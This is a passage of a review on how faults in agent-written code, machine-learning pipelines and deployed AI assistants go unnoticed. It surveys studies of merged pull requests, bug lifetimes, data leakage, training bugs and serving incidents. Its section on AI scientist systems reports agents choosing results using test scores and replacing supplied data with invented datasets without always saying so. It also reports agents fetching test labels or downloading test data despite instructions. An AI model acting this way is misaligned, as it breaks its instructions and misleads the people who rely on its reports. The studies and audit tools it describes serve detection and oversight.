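*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used the analysis tool SonarQube to check Python projects before and after 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had fixed bugs. About 16% of the pull requests introduced at least one new warning. Of the 1,190 new warnings, 89% were code smells, which are patterns that a tool associates with code that is hard to maintain or insecure. The most common smell was the same piece of text copied into several places. SonarQube classified only 48 of the warnings as bugs, and nearly half of those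 were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a program. The study did not compare the agents' pull requests with human ones.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 4,027 by people. Among the 8,933 pull requests whose code the study could scan, 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people contained a security smell. The scan matches text patterns, and an early version of one pattern mistook ordinary import statements for a security weakness, inflating the count for that category about 150-fold. Kraishan caught and corrected the error, but it shows that a smell flagged by the scan isn't necessarily a defect.

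Warnings can also outlast the change that caused them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a warning from an agent's commit remains in the latest version of the project. The method matches the tool's rule and some surrounding code, since line numbers shift. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, in their review of earlier work, report that the study found 22.7% of the warnings had survived. Some of the others may have disappeared because someone rewrote the file for an unrelated reason.

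Later edits are an even less direct measure of defects. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories for at least five months to test the fear that teams merge agent code quickly and soon rewrite it. Within the same repository, an agent's line was 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given moment (a hazard ratio of 0.83), but this result held only when each pull request counted equally. In their example of how much the weighting matters, 99 pull requests add 10 lines each that nobody touches, and one adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later. The reformatting changes 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests.

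*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by the same researchers, varied nine such choices. Agent code still lasted longer under almost every combination for agents that developers supervise closely, mainly GitHub Copilot. For Devin, which developers leave to work more independently, the result depended on the method. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner when they treated every line as independent, but only three did after accounting for how a single commit can change thousands of lines in one repository. In comparisons within repositories, no analysis found a difference.

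Rahman, Begoug and Shihab used language models to classify the commits that changed either kind of code, and only about a quarter were classified as bug fixes. An edit may also add a feature or follow a change elsewhere, so a study of code survival cannot show whether agents write more faults.

Bug fixes made after merging give some evidence of how long faults stay hidden. Xia and Miller followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026 and classified the purpose of each later commit. Agent and human lines changed at similar overall rates, but within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Bug fixes changed agent lines at 1.49 times the rate for human lines (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.12).

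Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied a similar design to their own data and found a corresponding ratio of 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither differed reliably from 1. Xia and Miller's classifier agreed closely with a human on 100 commits, so it may be more accurate than those keywords, but their conclusion still needs to be checked with a second set of labels.

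Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified repairs individually. They looked for later pull requests that their dataset marked as fixes and that changed one of the same files within 30 days, and found them after 22.9% of agent merges. Two people labeled a sample, and a language model judged the rest. The model agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other. 4.5% of agent merges had a verified repair, so in about four cases out of five the later fix was for something else.

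In the period that covers both groups, 3.7% of agent merges and 2.3% of human merges had a verified repair. Within the same repositories, the odds of a verified repair were 1.62 times as high for agent code as for human code. Half of the repairs found within 30 days came in the first week. The search covered only pull requests in AIDev, which includes only a sample of human pull requests. People made 89% of the repairs found for human code, so the missing pull requests could understate the human rate and overstate the odds ratio. They may also inflate the reported 69.6% share of agent faults that the same agent repaired.

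Reverting a merged change, which means taking it back out, can be evidence of a fault. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found revert rates of 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ reliably from people. The method searches for revert-style messages in later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, so it apparently also counts reverts of other changes to that file. The Codex figure includes many repositories with no human comparison, so its low rate may partly reflect less active projects.

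| Study | What it counts | Follow-up | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Pull requests with a new tool warning | None after merging | 15.7% | Not measured |
| Rahman, Begoug and Shihab | Lines that anyone edited, each pull request counting equally | At least 5 months | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a bug-fixing commit changed | 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |
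| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests with a verified repair | 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| Kraishan | Pull requests with a later revert-style commit on the main file | 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |

Both studies that tried to isolate repairs found more of them for agent code. Neither shows that the agents caused the difference, because developers choose which tasks to give them.

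### Tracing a fix back to its cause

To work out when a fault began, researchers have to find the commit that introduced it. They usually use SZZ, an algorithm named after its three inventors' initials. It identifies a commit that fixed a fault, often by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or "crash". For each line that the fix deleted or replaced, it finds the earlier commit that last changed that line. That commit is the suspected origin, and the time from it to the fix is the fault's estimated lifetime.

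Every step of SZZ can introduce errors. In their review of earlier research, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab cite a well-known study in which 36% of the commits that keywords had marked as bug fixes were not bug fixes. A real fix may also include unrelated tidying, which leads SZZ to trace lines that had nothing to do with the bug. Looking up the last change to a line identifies its true origin in only 75% to 91% of cases, because moving or reformatting a line makes it look new. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (2026) also describes how SZZ can wrongly attribute bugs to changes in formatting or file properties.

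The basic SZZ method also has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. If an agent omitted a check on user input, the fix may add the check and delete nothing. Missing protections were the largest group of silent failures in Bai and colleagues' study, so SZZ may be weakest on a kind of fault that agents often produce.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) applied keywords and SZZ to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and the same number of human ones, all from Python projects. SZZ traced bugs to agents' pull requests slightly less often than to people's. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and all were negligible in size. This seems to conflict with the higher repair rates above, but tracing errors can hide a modest difference between two groups.

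Developers sometimes record which commit introduced a bug. In the Linux kernel, they can name it in a "Fixes" tag on the commit that repairs the bug. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, has used these tags to compare how many bugs each release introduced and how many it fixed. A tag records a developer's judgement, which is usually better than a search for deleted lines, but it exists only for bugs that somebody found, traced and tagged.

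### How long bugs last in human-written software

The largest baseline comes from the Linux kernel's tags. In a study for Pebblebed, an investment firm, Jenny Guanni Qu used them to match 125,183 bugs with their fixes. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years, and one buffer overflow in networking code lasted 20.7 years. The median was only 0.7 years, and 86.5% of the bugs came to light within five years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* The mean is much higher because a minority of bugs stayed hidden for a very long time. Qu's follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026), notes that race conditions, which depend on the exact timing of two operations, lasted more than twice as long as other types.

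*Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (Callaghan, van der Spuy and Fischer, 2025) found a similar pattern in 16 Java and Python projects. Developers fixed many faults on the day they appeared. The rest most commonly lasted between about four months and a year and a half. These lifetimes are underestimates, because they are counted from the oldest version in which the researchers could still reproduce the fault. A typical version contained 3 to 10 known faults, although the original datasets listed only one per version.

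Li and Paxson calculated the median lifetime of security bugs in each of many projects. The median of those medians was 438 days, and the figure was higher for other bugs, according to *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023).

These lifetimes run from the faulty commit to the repair, so they include the time a known bug waited for a fix. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) separates the time to detect a bug from the time to fix it. The time to detect covers both the visibility delay and the notice delay. Supervisors need this detection time to know where to look, but repository histories alone rarely contain it.

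### Does a late fix cost more?

Textbooks often claim that a fault costs many times more to fix if nobody finds it until a later stage of development. This is plausible because a mistake in the requirements can spread into the design, hundreds of lines of code, the tests and the manual, and a late fix has to correct all of them.

*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces most citations for the claim that faults cost more to fix later to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related work. Boehm drew on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. Later support includes reports from Nortel and NASA, and expert estimates that a fault in a large project cost 137 times (Toshiba) or 117 times (IBM) as much to fix after delivery as early on. Nobody can now check most of the underlying data. Other projects showed much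 smaller increases. At NASA's Johnson Space Flight Center, for example, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early on and 1.5 hours late.

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged the minutes they spent on each defect.

| Where the mistake was made | Median fix in an early check | Median fix in a late test |
|---|---|---|
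| Requirements | 13 minutes, requirements review | 24 minutes, system test |
| Design | 11 minutes, design review | 14 minutes, acceptance test |
| Code | 10 minutes, code review | 16 minutes, acceptance test |

Only one delay in finding mistakes produced a statistically reliable increase in the time to fix them. Mistakes from the planning phase took 8 minutes to fix when found in a requirements review and 24 minutes when found in unit tests. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes took at least 42 minutes in review and at least 126 minutes in the system test, but that increase could be due to chance.

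These results count against a universal law of steeply rising costs. However, the data end at acceptance testing, so they do not cover faults found after release, which are the most important case for merged code. The projects were also small (median team of six, median length of 61 days), and all followed one structured development method.

A fault can do more harm the longer it stays hidden, even if it gets no harder to fix. Correcting the rounding rule might take ten minutes on any date, but the number of wrong invoices grows every month. The case for finding faults early therefore depends mainly on how fast the harm accumulates. None of the post-merge studies above measured how long people spent repairing agent code.

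### Faults that nobody has found yet

A fault that first shows on day 200 won't be recorded in a study that ends after 90 days. Researchers call such an observation censored, meaning that the fault stayed hidden for at least 90 days but how much longer is unknown. If agents' faults surfaced as slowly as the kernel's known bugs, more than half of them would appear too late to be counted even in Xia and Miller's 180-day figures.

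Tracking agent-written and human-written code for the same length of time makes the comparison fairer, but the results can still be biased. If agents' faults tend to surface later than people's, a short study will make agents look more reliable than they are. Code that few people use or inspect will also look reliable, because nobody reports its faults.

Censoring can also make agent-written code appear to improve over time. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into quarters and found that bugs traced to agents dropped between the second and third quarters. They suggest better agents and more experienced reviewers as causes. But they stopped collecting data in November 2025, so bugs in later pull requests had less time to appear, which could also produce the drop.

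The kernel data have a similar weakness. Pebblebed reports that the share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Bugs from 2022 that are still hidden are missing from the total, which inflates the 69%. The 0% is also suspect because developers widely adopted the "Fixes" tag only after 2010, so earlier repairs left no such record.

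Longer follow-up helps reveal hidden faults, but it also changes the sample. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab required eight months of follow-up, they lost 61.7% of Devin's lines because its newer pull requests no longer qualified. In one estimate, the rate at which Devin's code was changed rose from 0.90 to 1.70 times the rate for human code. Losing those pull requests contributed more to this shift than the extra months did. By the time a long follow-up ends, developers may also have stopped using the agents studied.

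**Planted faults.** One remedy is to insert faults deliberately and record when someone finds them. The start date is then certain, and the faults still hidden at the end stay in the calculation. Suppose a team plants ten faults on the first day of a 90-day trial:

| Day | What happens | Faults still being followed just before | Estimated share still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Someone finds a fault | 10 | 90% |
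| 12 | Someone finds a fault | 9 | 80% |
| 20 | Someone deletes a file that contains a fault, for unrelated reasons | 8 | 80% |
| 30 | Someone finds a fault | 7 | 69% |
| 60 | Someone finds a fault | 6 | 57% |
| 90 | The trial ends with five faults unfound | 5 | 57% |

The four faults that someone found had lasted 27 days on average, and a careless report might give that as the typical delay. The last column uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which several of the studies above also apply:

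$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of faults found on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still being followed just before that day. The deleted fault counts toward $n_i$ until day 20 but never toward $d_i$. More than half of the faults are probably still hidden after 90 days, so the median delay is longer than that.

To estimate a mean, the team has to assume something about the days after the trial. If every hidden fault has the same chance of discovery each day, the estimated mean is the total time under observation divided by the number of discoveries, or 577 / 4 ≈ 144 days. The long tail in Callaghan and colleagues' data suggests that this chance falls as a fault ages, which would make the true mean longer.

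Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults exist. If reviewers find 4 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, their detection rate is 40%, which suggests about 30 real faults in total. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. If they are too obvious, the team will overestimate the reviewers' detection rate and underestimate the number of real faults. The team must remove every planted fault before release.

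**Two independent reviews.** Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, requires no planted faults. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer is equally good at finding all the others, the 15 faults are also about half of the total $N$:

$$\frac{10}{20} = \frac{15}{N} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

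The reviewers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain. With numbers this small, the total could be anywhere from 25 to about 36 by chance alone.

The estimate assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the other found it. Suppose the code also contains 20 faults caused by a misread requirement, and both reviewers misread it the same way. Neither list includes those faults, so the formula still gives 30 when the true total is 50. The estimate is too low whenever both reviewers find the same easy faults and miss the same hard ones, because their lists overlap too much. If they divided the files between them, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

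Two reviewing agents built on the same model are especially likely to share blind spots. Bai and colleagues saw different frameworks running on one model produce similar insecure solutions. Pairing a person with a static-analysis tool, or pairing two people who work from different documents, would make shared mistakes less likely, though the estimate would still leave out any fault that neither can recognise.

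## Why do errors in machine-learning pipelines surface late?

A machine-learning pipeline turns data into a working model in stages. Someone collects the data, splits it into training and test sets, trains a model, evaluates it, and serves it to users. Some agents now carry out most of these stages. A mistake in ordinary code may crash the program or fail a test, but a pipeline with a mistake in it usually still produces a model that gets a score. Nobody knows in advance what the score should be, so a wrong one is hard to recognise. The mistake tends to surface at a later stage or outside the pipeline, when someone measures the model in a way the mistake doesn't affect.

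### Data collection

Errors in the data have the most stages to pass through. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. The practitioners worked in fields such as cancer detection and loan allocation. The researchers use the term data cascades for compounding events in which a problem with the data causes harm further down the pipeline. They describe cascades as invisible, delayed and often avoidable, and put their prevalence at 92%. That figure depends on what practitioners noticed and remembered, and it doesn't measure how long the delays were.

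Research agents collect much of their data by querying scientific databases. In ToolUniverse, a platform built for this, a wrapper turns the agent's call into a request, and the database answers it through its API, the interface it offers to other programs. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited this chain in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*. They counted a call as a silent failure if it appeared to succeed, the answer was not good enough for the task, and neither the agent nor the user was alerted.

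They had one agent read each resource's documentation and propose where information might go missing. Another agent then ran several test queries for each suspected failure. Two of the authors checked 198 test cases from 15 resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API layer, 25 to the wrapper layer, and 11 to the resource itself or the agent's interpretation, but could not place the other three. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

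The Electron Microscopy Data Bank holds more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. When more entries match, the request still succeeds, and the wrapper passes on the truncated list without warning the agent. If the agent then counts the list to report how many structures of some type exist, it presents the search limit as a scientific finding.

Empty results can mislead in the same way. One agent searched ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations" when the correct search term was "FDAAA 801". The search returned nothing, just as it would if no such trials existed. An agent can also misread a complete answer that lacks units. In another test, an agent read a significance score of 500 as a raw count. The database defines that score as $-10\log_{10}(q)$, so 500 means $q = 10^{-50}$, an extremely strong result. Singh and colleagues found that the agent generally reported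 obvious failures, such as refused access, but often didn't mention that a result might be truncated.

The test cases targeted suspected failures, so the 91 failures in 198 cases are not a failure rate. Comparing documentation is also better at finding gaps between layers than mistakes by the agent. The split between the layers is approximate. For example, Singh and colleagues assign the cap on search results to the wrapper in their list of cases, but describe the API as enforcing it.

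### Splitting and data leakage

A test score is meant to predict how a model will do on data it hasn't seen. In data leakage, information from the test data reaches the model before the test, which makes the score too high.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict a disease from records of patient visits, and splits the visits at random. Of the 2,000 visits in the test set, 600 belong to patients whose other visits are in the training set. The model has in effect memorised these patients and is right about 98% of them. On unfamiliar patients it is right 70% of the time. The test score is

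$$0.3 \times 98\% + 0.7 \times 70\% = 78.4\%$$

The program runs without an error, and the team has no reason to question a good score. The first sign of a problem comes when the hospital uses the model on new patients and the model is right only 70% of the time. Even then, the team needs enough cases to rule out chance. After 100 new patients, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 4.6 percentage points, so a shortfall of 8.4 points could still be chance. After 400, the standard error is 2.3 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation. If doctors can confirm the diagnosis only six months after the visit, the visibility delay grows by six months.

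Leakage can happen even if no test case enters the training data. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, gives the example of a short program that trains two models, scores both on the test set, and lets the researcher report the better one. Because the test set helped choose the model, it no longer gives an independent score. In an older experiment that Roth cites, the labels were random, so the true error rate was 50%, but choosing settings and estimating the error on the same data gave estimates of about 38% to 42%.

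Roth also cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage, across 30 scientific fields. To measure the effect of leakage, Roth ran the same workflow with and without it on 2,047 datasets and compared AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Using the evaluation scores to choose among options raised AUC by 0.040. Rescaling all the data before splitting it, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed AUC by less than 0.005.

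### Checks that reject a bad workflow

Roth's software, available for Python and R, is designed to stop leakage when a program calls a function. The `split` function divides the data and records a fingerprint of each part's contents. The `fit` function, which trains a model, rejects data that is marked as test data or did not come from `split`. Researchers can call `evaluate` any number of times on the validation data, which is reserved for comparing models. They can call `assess` only once on a test set, and a second call raises an error before it produces a score. The checks in `fit` and `assess` reduce the visibility delay to zero for the mistakes they catch.

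The checks only cover what passes through these functions, which leaves several gaps:

- **New sessions:** The record of used test sets disappears when the session restarts. This matters for agents that start afresh with every prompt.
- **Repeated splits:** Splitting the same data again with a different random seed produces new fingerprints, so the software treats the new test set as unused.
- **Leaks already in the data:** If someone derives a column from the correct answers before the split, the software sees an ordinary column.
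- **Data it can't fingerprint:** Tables with certain column types bypass the fingerprinting without a warning, so the check itself can fail silently.

The software would not catch the hospital's mistake either. Roth provides a version of `split` that keeps all of a patient's visits together, but the user has to know to choose it. Roth, who also distributes the software, has not yet run a study with users, so it is unknown whether the software reduces leakage in practice.

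### Training

During training, developers mainly watch the loss, which measures how badly the model fits its training data. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a falling loss shows only that the model is fitting the data it receives. That data could be wrong, or the software could later save or export the wrong weights (the numbers that make up the model).

Plumbline, Amazon's system for checking language-model training, found 61 problems across five models and three training frameworks in September and October 2026, and 32 of them were silent. Some of its checks create a situation with only one correct result. Before loading a model, Plumbline fills every weight with a "not a number" marker, so any weight the loading code skips still holds the marker afterward. To test exporting, it trains for one step with the learning rate set to zero. That step should change nothing,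 so the exported weights must match the originals exactly. Wen and colleagues don't estimate how long the 32 silent problems would otherwise have stayed hidden.

Few delays have been measured, but *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-documented case from BLOOM-176B, a language model that developers trained in 2022 on 384 graphics processors (GPUs) for three and a half months. The training software divided the large layers among the GPUs but kept a full copy of each small layer on several of them, and those copies had to stay identical. Because of a bug, the software limited the size of updates only for the first GPU's copy, so the copies drifted apart while the loss and accuracy looked normal. The problem would have become obvious when the developers merged the pieces into one file, but they found it earlier, after 10 days, while investigating another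 error.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000, so the damage grew the longer the bug went undetected.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, a tool that looks for such errors directly. It records training programs that work properly and infers rules from them, such as that certain copies must match across GPUs. It then checks a new run against these rules while it is running. The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck caught 18 of them within one training iteration. Most of the ten-day delay in the BLOOM case therefore came from the choice of what to measure.

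The rate for errors in general may be lower than 18 out of 20, because Jiang and colleagues chose well-documented errors with known causes, and the tool targets incorrect operations rather than poor choices such as an unsuitable learning rate.

Developers can run some checks before training begins. The paper on *torchtest2* (2026), a tool for this, describes an older tool, Deep Checker, that compares the initial loss with its expected value. An untrained model that guesses evenly among ten categories should start with a loss of about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so a very different value suggests a fault. A check like this could not have caught the BLOOM bug, which had no effect until training started to update the weights.

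### When the evaluation itself is broken

A faulty evaluation can hide other faults because developers use it to judge every later change. In the hospital example, suppose a new bug lowers the accuracy on unfamiliar patients from 70% to 60%. The leaky test score falls only from 78.4% to 71.4%, which is still higher than the model's 70% accuracy on unfamiliar patients before the bug.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a silent failure of this kind in TRL, a widely used library for training language models. A one-line mistake replaced a correction for each token (a word or part of a word) with an average over the whole text. The loss fell as expected even though the software was computing the wrong updates. A contributor found the mistake by comparing the code with a published specification, much as Plumbline compares training with an independent reference.

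Bajaj also classified 36 public incidents with verifiable details and found that 53% were silent. Part of that share follows from the definitions, which count two of the six failure classes as silent. The sample leaves out failures that nobody has discovered.

### How AI scientist systems handled their own evaluations

An AI scientist system is an agent, or a group of agents, that carries out a research project from idea to finished paper and evaluates its own results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four ways of producing misleading results. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, a task the researchers invented so that the systems could not know the answers from their training.

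| Pitfall | How the researchers tested for it | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offered 20 datasets in random order, with their difficulty hidden but the best previous scores shown | Chose the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs that made a choice | Took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% when no scores were shown |
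| Data leakage | Gave 20% or 30% of the test cases the wrong label | Did not peek, but used different data in 2 of 20 runs | Did not peek, but used different data in 5 of 20 runs |
| Misusing metrics | Offered two equally valid metrics and made one look worse | Followed the order of the list: reported only one metric in all 20 runs with that metric first, and usually both otherwise | Reported neither metric in 16 of 40 runs |
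| Selecting results afterwards | Reversed the test scores of five candidate results | Picked the candidate with the worst training results in 10.0% of trials, up from 1.0% | Picked it in 49.0% of trials, up from 0% |

In the leakage test, a model that has learned the rule perfectly will disagree with every wrong label, so with 20% wrong labels it should score about 80%. A score well above that suggests that the system has seen the test labels. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset, not because it had seen the test labels. Its papers did not always mention the replacement. A reader who didn't know to expect a maximum of about 80% would have taken 100% for an excellent result.

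The selection test produced the clearest evidence of bias. In both systems, the step that chooses which result to pursue or report has access to the test scores. Neither system trained on test data, but the test scores influenced which results they selected, much as in Roth's example of a researcher who reports the better of two models.

Nobody appears to have repeated these four tests on newer systems, but there is evidence of actual leakage in some of them. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) compared several research agents on predicting the effects of protein mutations. They excluded Kosmos because it had retrieved the benchmark's labels and scores from the internet. Their own system, DiscoveryAgent, had downloaded test data in an earlier run despite instructions to avoid it. Roth's checks would probably not have stopped either system, because the checks cannot detect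 test data that comes from elsewhere.

### Finding errors in the paper or in the logs

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. Given only a project's paper, the model was 51% accurate, about the same as guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

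For data leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%. The systems had not leaked data on their own, so the researchers added leaks by hand and changed the code and logs to match. The papers may therefore have contained no evidence of the leaks. This is realistic, since a real leak may not appear in a paper either, but the gap is partly a result of how the researchers built the examples.

Queen and colleagues tested audit agents, which search the full record of a research project and answer questions about it. They took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent project and altered 25 to make the results look better. An audit agent running on GPT-5.6-Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that were false with the share of false claims that the agent flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

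The organisation of the record also affected how well auditors did, and they did worse with records from Kosmos and from a general coding agent. In the Kosmos record, only three of six auditors noticed that someone had raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the dataset summary referred to another file for the true value.

Human reviewers also found more errors when they had an audit agent. Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. The four with an audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors, and the four with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. The groups were tiny, and the reviewers with an audit agent also had the research records, so the study can't separate the value of the agent from the value of the records.

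Both experiments changed the claims but not the record, so an auditor could succeed by finding a mismatch. A flawed analysis in the record is harder to catch when the paper reports it faithfully. Audit agents can sometimes find such a flaw, and one traced DiscoveryAgent's download of test data to a particular round of the research. Queen and colleagues then blocked the relevant web addresses and reran the later rounds from the checkpoint at the end of round 5.

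### Serving

A model that passes every test can still give poor answers if the software that delivers it to users is faulty. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. One of them began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users started to complain early that month, but the company couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September. By then, a routine change to the distribution of traffic had increased the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour.

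Most of this was notice delay. As in a gray failure, users could see the problem while the company's own checks looked normal. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Averages also make such a bug hard to see. If the misdirected requests had received correct answers 10 percentage points less often, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.08 points. But some users were harmed more than others, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

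An earlier repair had hidden another of the bugs. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they believed was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This fault was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

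## How long do deployed agents fail before anyone notices?

The misrouting bug lasted a month even though Anthropic was using engineers and evaluations to monitor its own servers. An agent that works unattended for one person or one office usually has less protection. The few known delays in noticing failures of such agents range from hours to more than two months. These figures come mainly from one detailed record of a single system and a handful of well-reported incidents, because public databases seldom record how long a failure lasted. In several of the best-documented cases, evidence of the failure existed almost from the start, but nobody read it.

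### Eight weeks in one assistant system

Wu's assistant runs on one Mac, sends messages to its owner over WhatsApp and Discord, and has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing nightly digests from more than 1,100 notes. It has been in continuous use since early March 2026. By June it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether the system still obeys its operators' written rules.

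Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. Crashes that announced themselves didn't count. The incidents fall into five groups by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Reported silence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system or messaging app behaved in an unexpected way | 1 | Hours to weeks | A Mac text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for a week |
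| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | Days | A program expected a fixed number of lines per item, so one missing line shifted every later field |
| A layer of software discarded the error or its cause | 5 | Hours to days | An exhausted quota reached the owner only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| A language model turned faulty input into a convincing false report | 4 | Hours to days | An error page became industry news |
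| Someone skipped an operating step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | 13 hours to 60 days | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The 13-hour incident began when the agent saved a note that it had completed a task, accidentally using a file name that the system reserved for a special mode. In that mode, the model answers with a fixed code word when nothing needs attention, and another component deletes the code word from outgoing messages. Throughout the incident, every message from the owner got an empty reply, although each component worked as designed.

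According to Wu, how long a failure goes unnoticed depends on its mechanism. But the shortest and longest durations both occur in the last group, so the groups predict duration only loosely. The range is also approximate. Wu describes a nine-hour outage, which is shorter than the stated minimum, and a set of broken checks that went unnoticed "for months". The system was only about three months old, so no failure could have gone unnoticed for much longer than that.

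Several alarms failed together during the nine-hour outage. A quiet-hours filter blocked both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A connection checker logged a warning but alerted nobody, and a restart script reported success without testing whether the service had come back.

### An error page that became industry news

One nightly job asks a language model to extract signals from about 290 notes and then combine them into a short analysis. On one night, the job went wrong as follows:

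1. A note taken from the web contained a malformed character, which made a program stop halfway through writing a request to the model.
2. The server rejected the incomplete request with error 400, "Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote the error to standard output, the channel from which the next program took its data. Diagnostic messages belong on a separate channel, standard error.
4. The next program stored the error messages as if they were signals from the notes.
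5. The model looked for a theme in them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models, and the crisis was invented.
6. The system sent the analysis to the owner as a routine digest.

The first sign of the failure was in the stored data before the model wrote the analysis, so the visibility delay was close to zero for anyone who looked there. The owner saw only a well-written digest and would have had to doubt the news and check it to recognise the failure.

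The most important repair was sending the log messages to standard error. Handling only the malformed character would have left the system open to the next error of any kind. Wu found that whenever a failure recurred, the earlier repair had been of this narrower kind, fixing the trigger but not whatever had spread or hidden the error.

### Checks that could not see the fault

In the 60-day incident, macOS was blocking backups to an external drive. Over several weeks, the operators tested and rejected six explanations, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection. The tools they used to inspect the drive were under the same restriction as the backup job, so they returned nothing, and the diagnostic program recorded this as normal. The macOS log eventually showed the refusals, which occurred because jobs started by the Mac's scheduler do not have Full Disk Access permission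 by default.

By coincidence, the assistant had once told its owner to grant that permission. A system alert had been stored in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model mixed it into its answer to an unrelated question. Wu counts this as a fabrication because the model had no evidence for the advice.

Wu describes the 60 days both as a silence and as an investigation. People who spend weeks testing explanations already know that something is wrong, so noticing the failure probably took much less than 60 days, and diagnosis took the rest. Wu estimates that silent failures generally take 10 to 100 times longer to detect than to repair, but this case doesn't fit that estimate well. The harm was also only potential, since a missing backup does no damage until someone needs to restore the data.

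The broken checks had a simpler cause. The program that ran the governance checks looked for each check's code in one field of a configuration file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran an empty piece of code, which produced no error, and recorded a pass. About 8% of the 827 checks were therefore testing nothing. The operators discovered this when they deliberately broke a rule to test a new check and the check still passed.

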